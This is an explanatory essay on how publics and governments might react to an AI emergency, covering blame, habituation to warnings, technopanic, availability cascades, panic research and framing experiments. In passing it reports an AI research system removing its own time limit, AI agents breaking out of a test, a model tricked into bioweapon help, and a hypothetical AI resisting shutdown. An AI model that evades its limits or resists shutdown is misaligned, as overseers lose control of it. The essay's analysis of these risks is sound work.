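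People are likely to blame the wrong cause when the harm is spread out. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development expect that the news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would report a power failure and another a faulty software update, and the family of a prominent patient might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. If they had blamed a foreign state, their government might already have retaliated while the AI system kept running.

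Officials don't always need to know the cause before they act, as the RAND exercise showed. But a government would struggle to keep data centres closed for weeks if voters thought ordinary hackers were responsible.

Blaming a company can be fair and still lead to too narrow a response. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that Microsoft had not released its chatbot responsibly. A government that only blamed the company would demand better testing before release, and might never ask whether anyone knew how to control much more capable systems.

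People also grow used to incidents, and early false alarms make this worse. In *The Lemoine Effect*, named after a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's models was sentient, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved and the concern is reasonable, people have learned to ignore it. Roose admitted that a few months before his own conversation with Sydney, he had rolled his eyes at the engineer, Blake Lemoine.

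Scott Alexander goes further in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), predicting that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". One of his examples is an AI research system that removed its own time limit. The system included a coding tool designed to fix errors, and running out of time had shown up as an error, so what sounds like an escape attempt has an ordinary explanation. Alexander accepts that such explanations are often right. But people can have a good reason to dismiss each incident and still miss the trend. Gwern thinks many industrial accidents happen this way. Workers ignore a fault because nothing went wrong the last time, and investigators later find a long list of similar warnings.

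Finally, people can take a warning seriously and do the opposite of what the people who gave it wanted. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans noticed at once and knew who was responsible. They responded by racing, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. An alarming display of AI by a rival country could have the same effect. *AI fire alarm scenarios* puts an 8% probability on a scenario in which military leaders become convinced that human-level AI is five to ten years away and would give their country an important advantage, and it describes this as worse than having no alarm.

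Developers could draw the wrong lesson too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks a model into helping make a biological weapon. The developer might reply that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to see through it, so the answer is to build a smarter one. That argument would be hard to rebut, because a smarter model might well have caught the trick.

### What would count against the view

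Someone who holds this view can explain almost any outcome. If the public ignores an incident, they can say the warning failed. If the public reacts, they can say it may have learned the wrong lesson, or that the incident was too bad to count as a warning.

To make the view testable, its supporters would have to say beforehand what they do not expect to happen. A reasonable test would be an incident that killed nobody but persuaded many previously unworried people that AI itself was dangerous. Attention alone would not count against the view, but it would be strong evidence against it if a government or company took a costly measure against that danger within weeks and kept it in place after the news coverage had faded.

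The June 2026 order against Anthropic meets part of this test. US officials acted although there were no visible victims, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody acts before a disaster. But the order did not result from public alarm, and it lasted less than three weeks.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Fortune (2026) judged that his warning had a greater effect than the departures of Geoffrey Hinton from Google in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI in 2024, although both scientists were far more eminent. If people simply grew tired of warnings, his should have attracted less notice than earlier ones. The warning was also disputed, as the view predicts. A commentator in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* questioned how a 27-year-old who had been at the company for five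 months at most could already be a whistleblower.

### Small incidents and early explanations

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that people need an alarm. Grace points out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that concern usually builds in small steps. For example, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and somebody gets up to look.

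Concern about larger dangers can build in the same way. In the 1970s a few scientists began to worry about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Others disputed their concerns throughout, but those concerns led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on precautions. Several countries restricted chlorofluorocarbons after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, years before anyone discovered the ozone hole.

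If AI incidents accumulate like this, Sydney may have mattered even though no government acted on it. The two sceptics who changed their minds are only slight evidence for this. More incidents could also divide people. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* gives the example of climate change, where half of the public became more sceptical even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. And accumulation is slow, so although it might produce a law before an emergency, it would not help officials who had a day to persuade the public that a new incident was serious.

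For that, people would have to understand the danger beforehand, which is why many who hold this view want to explain it now rather than wait for a disaster. Someone who already knew why an AI system might resist being switched off, and what a government could do about it, could recognise such an incident quickly and know what to ask for. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Some American officials already wanted to topple its government, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them the chance, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. But the response might not fit the danger, as with mad cow disease and genetically modified food.

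Early explanation can also backfire. If campaigners describe one scenario in detail, people may take it for a forecast and dismiss an incident that looks different. If they call every incident a sign of catastrophe, they will bring about the Lemoine effect. Karnofsky avoided this in his response to Sydney. He conceded that the chatbot was no global threat and that its behaviour might be easy to fix. But he insisted that companies were building systems they did not understand and that an easy fix could give false reassurance.

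Grace suggests another way to prepare. People leave a building when the alarm rings partly because somebody decided long ago that they must. People can write or follow such a rule without looking frightened. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing agents works in a similar way. A government could decide in advance what evidence would lead it to isolate a data centre. People could still argue about whether the evidence met the threshold, but they would not have to decide how worried to be during an emergency. However, if the government set the threshold low enough to catch ambiguous incidents, it would sometimes isolate a data centre unnecessarily.

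## The view that overreaction is the greater danger

Some people worry more that a government would shut down a harmless AI than that it would ignore a dangerous one. They expect a frightened public to demand action before anyone knows what has happened, and they expect officials to comply.

People who hold this view can point to the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. Rumours of a bomb or a missile spread quickly. According to *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999), the responsible officials took the rumours seriously in public because a denial would have seemed callous or reckless, though there are signs that they did not believe them. A White House commission proposed new security measures 45 days after it was formed, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month. The measures cost taxpayers an estimated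 $400 million a year and may have caused deaths by making some people drive instead of fly. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour in one of the aircraft's tanks had exploded.

Public pressure in an AI emergency could easily push ministers to overreact. If computers failed at several hospitals and people blamed a rogue AI agent, a minister who asked for another week to investigate would look careless, while one who isolated the wrong data centre would look decisive, at least at first. Nobody could easily prove afterwards that the move had been unnecessary, because supporters could always say that it had prevented something worse.

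People also respond little to differences in probability when a danger is vivid. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people would pay about the same to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water even when the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one. If voters think about AI this way, a remote chance of catastrophe could produce as much pressure for a shutdown as a likely one. But people who ignore probabilities can also do too little about a large risk, so these experiments don't show that overreaction is the more common mistake.

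### Technopanic and threat inflation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, wrote the best-known account of overreaction to technology. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. Comic books, films and video games have all set off technopanics.

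Thierer thinks technopanics depend on threat inflation, in which elites try to make people more worried than a disinterested analysis would justify. They typically describe something frightening, claim that it will happen unless the government acts, and conclude that it must act. For example, some people argue that cyberattacks will get worse until one is catastrophic, so governments should regulate computer networks comprehensively now. Thierer replies that the evidence for such claims may be weak, that something else may be causing the harm, and that a milder remedy may work. These possibilities are also worth considering before a shutdown. Even if an AI agent had caused a blackout, cutting off that agent might be enough.

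Judging a warning to be inflated requires a disinterested analysis of the threat to compare it with. Researchers have had decades to study whether comic books corrupt children, but experts still disagree widely about whether AI could escape human control. Anyone who calls a warning about that risk inflated is therefore assuming an answer to a disputed question.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the account to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics are reasonable. But they argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from other risks and leads to extreme proposals, such as Yudkowsky's 2023 call for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They say that coverage escalated after Roose's conversation with Sydney, until *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

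They also list signs of a technopanic: quasi-religious language, references to dystopian films, calls for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. Only the last is a flaw in an argument. People who use quasi-religious language can still be right, and it would be natural for them to ask for sweeping controls if the danger were as great as they believed.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to organisations that test messages on the public to find which ones turn people against AI, though he respects people who sincerely believe that AI could cause human extinction. A large study by a British group found that the extinction message had largely failed, while messages about AI in warfare and environmental damage did better. Messages about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. Ng thinks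 exaggerated fear of nuclear power led countries to burn other fuels instead, causing millions of early deaths from air pollution, and he fears that it will hold back AI in the same way.

Companies and political parties also test messages, and testing a message doesn't make it false. The study also offers little evidence that fear of extinction is spreading rapidly among the public. American utilities were already cancelling nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, so fear can't explain the whole decline of nuclear power. But if exaggerated fear did keep coal plants open, people died as a result, and nobody counted them as victims of an overreaction.

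Most of the people making this argument have something to gain. Ng's letter appeared on the website of his own company, which teaches people to build AI. Thierer works for the R Street Institute and Barkley for the Abundance Institute, both of which oppose heavy regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested billions of dollars in technology companies, including AI developers, also writes about exaggerated fears. In *Availability Cascades*, he calls Kuran and Sunstein's theory the most important idea he has come across in 20 years.

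Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe "Panic-as-a-Business", in which groups that warn of extinction ask for all resources to go to preventing it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, had received $665.8 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. The Center for AI Safety, which published a statement on extinction two months after the letter, was funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long worried about AI. AI companies can also gain from alarm, because warnings that their product might end the world make it sound powerful. Ng adds that large developers call AI dangerous to block free competitors. People on every side have interests, which are a reason to check their figures but do not settle who is right.

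### How an alarm feeds itself

Kuran and Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because more people are expressing it, which leads still more people to express it. One of their examples is the alarm over Alar, a chemical that American farmers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their appearance.

1. **Something makes the danger easy to picture.** People often judge how likely a thing is by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* showed a skull and crossbones over a red apple. It reported an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 of the preschool children exposed to it.
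2. **People who know little rely on others.** Few parents could assess the toxicology, but they could see schools and shops getting rid of apples. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade.
3. **Doubters keep quiet.** No politician wanted to tell worried parents to wait for more research. In such a reputational cascade, people say what is socially safe, so the public hears less disagreement than there is.
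4. **Campaigners keep the subject in the news.** The environmental group had planned for people to hear its message repeatedly from many outlets, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign against pesticides.
5. **Institutions respond.** The manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling Alar for food in the United States. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

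People who join a cascade need not be stupid, since someone who knows little about a chemical may be wise to copy people who seem to know more. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their examples include the struggle for black civil rights. The theory explains how a belief can spread quickly, whether the belief is true or false.

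### Whether the alarms were mistaken

Alar is less clear a mistake than it first appears. Kuran and Sunstein report that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later put the risk at one in 250,000, and that a United Nations panel found no danger to people. But the EPA had begun a special review of Alar in 1984, after tests linked it to tumours in animals, and had proposed a ban weeks before the broadcast. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the agency then estimated five deaths for every 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime, a risk the agency considered too low to justify emergency action. Alar's food uses ended in November 1989, according to EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989). EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993) still classed the chemical as a probable human carcinogen.

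In *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, the journalist Elliott Negin defends the alarm over the chemical Alar but concedes that viewers confused a long-term, cumulative risk with an immediate danger. Elizabeth Whelan, president of the American Council on Science and Health, replied that virtually every reputable scientific body had found Alar harmless on apples. Negin answered that two of the bodies she named had never issued an official statement on it, and that the council's funders included Uniroyal, which made Alar.

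Even if Alar was worth banning, people may have been wrong to think they had to pour away their apple juice that day. The same mistake would be serious in an AI emergency, because officials would have to judge both whether the system was dangerous and how soon it would cause harm.

The Alar scare also suggests that dismissals can spread as alarms do. Negin found roughly 80 articles and reviews from 1995 and 1996 that commented on whether Alar had been a real risk, and all but a handful treated the scare as a fuss over nothing. A critic of the public relations industry told Negin that food companies had campaigned to persuade journalists that it was a hoax. If that is right, the favourite example of a false alarm is famous partly because of a cascade of dismissals.

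Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a local resident, organised her neighbours after reading frightening newspaper reports. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave. Other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay, and the state agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more, the day after residents took two EPA officials hostage. Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein think it remains unproven that the site ever posed a significant risk. They also think the money could have saved many more lives if the government had spent it on other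 dangers.

Later studies give the sceptics some support. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) found 304 cancers among about 5,000 former residents, 5% fewer than state rates would predict. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above expectation, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. An earlier study, *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (2008), could not show any difference in overall death rates. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* concludes that residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects.

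However, *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) found significantly more premature births among children born at Love Canal before the relocation. *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (Clapp, 2009) adds that nobody could properly measure exposure before 1978 and that many residents were still young when the mortality study ended. The families had also left, so their later health doesn't show what would have happened if they had stayed.

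### Fear, precaution and panic

People use the word "panic" for three different things, and all of them could happen in an AI emergency.

- **Fear.** Someone lies awake after reading that an AI agent has attacked a power station.
- **Costly precaution.** The same person withdraws their savings, keeps their children at home or demands that the government close a data centre.
- **Disorderly flight or violence.** A crowd tramples people on the way out of a building, or attacks engineers whom it blames for the emergency.

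The public reaction to Love Canal and Alar was mostly fear and costly precaution, though the hostage-taking at Love Canal went further. Disaster films show flight and violence, which are rare in real disasters. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) quotes the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in the United States, as saying that nearly 700 field studies had produced only "a very few marginal instances" of anything that could be called panic behaviour. Mawson (2005) concludes that people in danger mostly help each other.

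Clarke describes a 1977 Kentucky nightclub fire that killed 165 people. Customers lined up calmly at the exits. Some screamed and pushed when the smoke reached them, but they did not attack one another to get out. More would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. In the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, almost everyone below the floors the planes hit survived, largely because the evacuation was orderly.

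*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* explains that panic is rare because people must usually believe that they are about to be trapped, that escape routes are closing, that only flight can save them and that nobody can help. An attack on banks or power grids would put few people in that position. But most of this research is about fires, storms and earthquakes, which are easier to see than an AI attack and might end sooner. The research is a good reason not to expect stampedes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would take harmful precautions. For example, if enough people withdraw their savings, they can cause a sound bank to fail even though each of them is behaving sensibly.

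The famous panic over Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds* was largely a legend. Welles broadcast the play on 30 October 1938 in the form of news bulletins about a Martian invasion, and newspapers reported mass hysteria the next day. The psychologist Hadley Cantril, in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), estimated that about six million people heard it and that at least a million were frightened. But his team interviewed only 135 people in depth, and chose most of them because the broadcast had upset them. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), cite a telephone ratings survey of 5,000 households that night, in which only 2% said they were listening to Welles.

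Some listeners were terrified by the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*. For *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz read around 2,000 letters that people wrote after the broadcast, and found that frightened listeners were a minority and that very few of them had fled. Many people telephoned a newspaper, the police or a relative to find out whether the news was true. Newspapers had been losing advertising to radio, which gave them a motive to make radio look irresponsible. The story of a mass panic may still lead officials to expect far more disorder than they would get.

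### Officials who fear panic

In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, the authorities keep a deadly threat to New Orleans secret. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that disaster films have repeated this plot ever since. Real officials sometimes behave the same way. During the Three Mile Island accident, Clarke writes, power company representatives did not tell the public or even government officials how serious it was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged people to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

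Clarke and Chess (2008) suggest in *Elites and Panic* that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They call their argument evocative, not definitive, and it can be hard to tell what officials are thinking. A power company with a damaged reactor, for example, has reasons besides fear of panic to play down the danger. People who learn that officials hid one danger have less reason to believe their next reassurance. Participants in RAND's exercise also worried about panic and vigilantism. If real officials kept quiet for that reason, they could lose the cooperation that a shutdown would require.

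### Whether people stop heeding warnings

A false alarm might also make people ignore a real one later. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because American forecasters issue many of them and about three quarters are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share, roughly the typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But those people misjudged how common false alarms were in their county,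 so it is unclear how the false alarms could have influenced them.

JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people said they would take shelter, and people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would. Simmons and Sutter's result deserves more weight because they counted deaths and injuries instead of relying on what people say they do, although something else about the areas with more false alarms could explain it.

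Hurricane evacuations resemble an AI shutdown in that people lose days of work and a good deal of money. In 1996 South Carolina evacuated parts of its coast for Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, the state had to decide how to respond to Hurricane Fran. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the earlier false alarm had little effect on whether residents chose to leave. But those residents knew that hurricanes were real. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and after a needless shutdown many people might conclude that the danger had been imaginary.

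Critics of AI safety advocates say that this is already happening. At a conference in 2024, Roose described a "crying wolf problem" in which companies keep releasing new systems, the world doesn't end, and people start to discount the warnings. Advocates reply that critics confuse a call for precautions with a prediction of disaster. Someone may want strict rules for a model while thinking it has only a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people could arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure until 2043. When one advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already been disproved, nobody supplied one, but many of the people who saw the request were probably sympathetic.

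Advocates also point to the Year 2000 computer bug. Because programmers spent years fixing it, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. This is a good reason not to judge an alarm only by what happened next. But anyone whose prediction fails can say that the precautions worked, so advocates need to show what the precautions did, as programmers could by pointing to the faulty code they had repaired.

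The critics' charge is strongest against rules that would apply too early. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict requirements for models above a certain amount of computing power, including the withdrawal of any model whose developers could not prove it trustworthy. A model above the lower limit was already free to download. Proposals like this can make advocates look wrong even if they never predicted the model would do harm. But the attention paid to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic suggests that, so far, the public is still listening.

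A needless shutdown would hurt people even if nobody panicked and everyone obeyed the next warning. The June order against Anthropic took tools away from people defending computer networks. A wider shutdown could delay operations in hospitals and ruin small firms, and few of the people affected would have had any say in the decision. These harms are a strong reason to prefer the narrowest response that would work and to review it quickly. They give little reason to withhold information from the public, because frightened people are seldom violent, and the disputes over Alar and Love Canal do not show that they are usually wrong.

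## How much news framing changes what people believe about AI

All three predictions about an AI emergency assume that news coverage changes opinion. People would demand a shutdown or overreact only after hearing something alarming, and they would dismiss a real warning only if a company's reassuring explanation persuaded them. Several experiments have measured how much reading about AI changes what people think of it, and most found small changes.

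### The same facts or different facts

Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different words. The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. When other people read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22% chose it.

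Officials could use the same trick when describing a shutdown. If cutting off some data centres would disable a fifth of a country's hospital systems, a minister could tell the public that four fifths would keep working.

Emphasis framing stresses different facts about the same subject, as Sacks and Anthropic did when they described the flaw in Fable 5. Nearly all the experiments on AI test this kind of framing. Their results are harder to interpret than those of experiments that change only the wording, such as from "200 saved" to "400 dead", which should not change anyone's mind. A reader who worries more after reading that AI agents have broken out of a test may simply be responding to new information.

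Some framing experiments also change the facts that readers are given. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 people in Germany a short mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside factory staff. One version said that serious injuries would fall by 30%, and another said that they would rise by 30%. The researchers call this emphasis framing, but the two versions contradict each other, so sensible readers should reach different views depending on which one they read.

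The articles hardly changed people's views of the robots, although readers noticed the slant and rated the positive articles as far more positive and reassuring than the negative ones. When readers rated the overall value of such robots out of 100, the positive group gave an average of 60.0 and the negative group 56.8. Their ratings of the benefits differed by only two points. The averages printed for perceived risk contradict the text about them, so that result is best left aside.

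### Headlines about extinction

Many critics, including Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from other risks of AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

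Each experiment had four groups. The first read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences between the groups would come from the subject rather than the writing.

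The extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 0.28 higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third. These differences are small. The average would rise by 0.28 if, out of 100 readers, 28 moved up one point or seven moved from 1 to 5, and the rest did not change.

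Even this may overstate the effect. In the third experiment, people also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose by 0.31, only about half as large a share of the scale as the rise on the shorter one. This could also be due to chance, because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by luck. After they corrected for this, the results on the shorter scale were still statistically significant, but the result on the longer one was not.

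Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on the ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In the first experiment, extinction headlines seemed to make people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Throughout the experiments, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

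This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals stop caring about bias or job losses. But the critics also worry that newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, will neglect those subjects, and an experiment on individual readers can't settle whether they will.

### Human-like wording and frightening content

Some critics object to the wording of AI news as well as the topics it covers. They say that language that makes AI sound human, such as calling a chatbot's false statement a "hallucination", may lead people to expect too much of these systems or to fear them for the wrong reasons. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

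Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral material about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the packets described the systems in human-like terms, and the others gave the same information without them. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. This design comes close to equivalence framing. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on subjects such as who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

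The wording made little difference. Across the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Other research suggests that wording can have a modest influence. In a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like language somewhat increased trust in AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the best definitions it tested made people less likely to think of AI as sentient, but those definitions also gave people new information by explaining that AI detects patterns in data.

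Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a packet of excerpts about severe dangers, including an excerpt that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading the packet, people thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for views of AI's social impact and about 37 for views of safety testing. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, but don't directly measure how much they changed.

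These results are less certain than they look because the researchers only compared people's answers before and after reading the danger packet, and did not compare those changes with the changes among people who read the neutral packets. People who have just read several pages of warnings can guess which way the researchers expect their answers to move, and may answer accordingly. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, which could explain some of the change. The result on social impact is more convincing because people answered the same question both times.

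Beliefs about losing control of AI would matter most in an AI emergency. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The data did not clearly favour either a change or no change in these beliefs, and with only 97 readers, the experiment could have missed a modest shift. But if several pages about catastrophe do not clearly make people more worried about losing control, a few headlines probably won't either.

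### Longer articles and public events

People may respond more to a full article than to five headlines. In May 2024 researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version promised that AI would improve health care, safety and education, and the other warned about errors and surveillance in the same areas. The negative article lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect daily life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the positive article raised them by 0.40.

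As a share of the scale, the negative article's effect was about twice that of the extinction headlines. The article was longer, and it dealt with schools and hospitals, which people know from experience. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which probably left more attentive people in the groups that read an article than in the group that did not. In an earlier American experiment with one-sentence messages, support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% after a hopeful sentence and 55% after a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

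The larger effect of the negative articles gives some support to people who fear overreaction. If bad news about AI changes opinions twice as much as good news, a day of alarming reports could outweigh a day of reassuring ones. But the articles may not have been equally strong, and the good news was about AI's benefits in general. During an emergency, people would want to hear that a particular system was under control, and they might respond quite differently to that.

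A public event can change minds further, at least among people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

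This audience's reaction is a poor guide to how the wider public would react, because the audience was already far more worried than most people before the talk began. There was also no comparison group. The difference between newcomers and experts still fits Latré and colleagues' point about nuclear power, that a wave of news can sway people who have no firm opinion. Most people who heard about a loss of control would be newcomers to the subject.

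### Worry, support and action

The experiment with the 400-word articles changed people's expectations of AI more than their views on policy. The negative version lowered expectations by 0.80 but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 on a scale of the same length. The positive version did not reduce support for regulation.

The most frightening messages may not win the most support for a policy. In a study of 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI catastrophe raised the sense of danger the most, but a hopeful one did more to build support for regulation, partly because it made people think that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, although answers about a pause also depend on how pollsters word the question. An official who wants people to accept a shutdown should therefore explain what it would achieve as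 well as why the system is dangerous.

People can also support a policy without being especially worried. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. In July 2026, participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious recommends a similar list, including a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" for a crisis. But participants give up nothing by supporting a kill switch in a focus group, and they might object if a company used one on a system they needed for work.

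Being well informed about AI does not reliably lead people to support regulating it either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of European Union rules, but this did not directly make them more likely to support legal requirements. Their support depended more on whether they thought existing rules went far enough. The study was a survey rather than an experiment, so it cannot establish what caused that support.

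Campaigners have tried to find out which messages would mobilise the public behind AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers used these choices to rank the themes.

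Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Extinction could also have ranked last for a simpler reason, that most people think it is unlikely.

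This method shows only which messages people prefer to others, so all 18 could have been persuasive, or none. It also didn't measure whether people would act on a message, such as by signing a petition or phoning a politician. Even the winning theme, jobs, calls for caution, because people in the accompanying focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

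The ranking might also change in an emergency. Extinction ranked low partly because it seemed remote, and an AI agent that had just shut down a power grid would not seem remote. But people might still see the blackout as a threat to their families and jobs rather than as an early sign of something that could kill everyone. Concern for their families and jobs would probably be enough to win support for stopping the agent. It would win less support for a halt to AI training, which makes sense mainly as protection against more capable systems that do not exist yet.

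### When people hear both sides

In nearly all the experiments so far, people read only one side before answering questions. During a real emergency, officials might say that an AI agent was spreading while its developer said that shutting it down would endanger patients. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) did much to turn research towards competing arguments like these. In such experiments, the effects of each side's strongest argument generally tend to cancel out when people see both at the same time.

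How much a counterargument offsets the original argument depends on its strength. In a debate over whether to allow a controversial rally, free speech and public safety are both strong considerations, while traffic delays are a weak one. A company that responded to evidence of a dangerous agent by talking about lost revenue would probably offset little of the government's argument, but it might offset most of it by showing that an intensive-care unit would lose its monitoring system. Even if average opinion doesn't change, people may have moved in opposite directions, leaving the country more divided.

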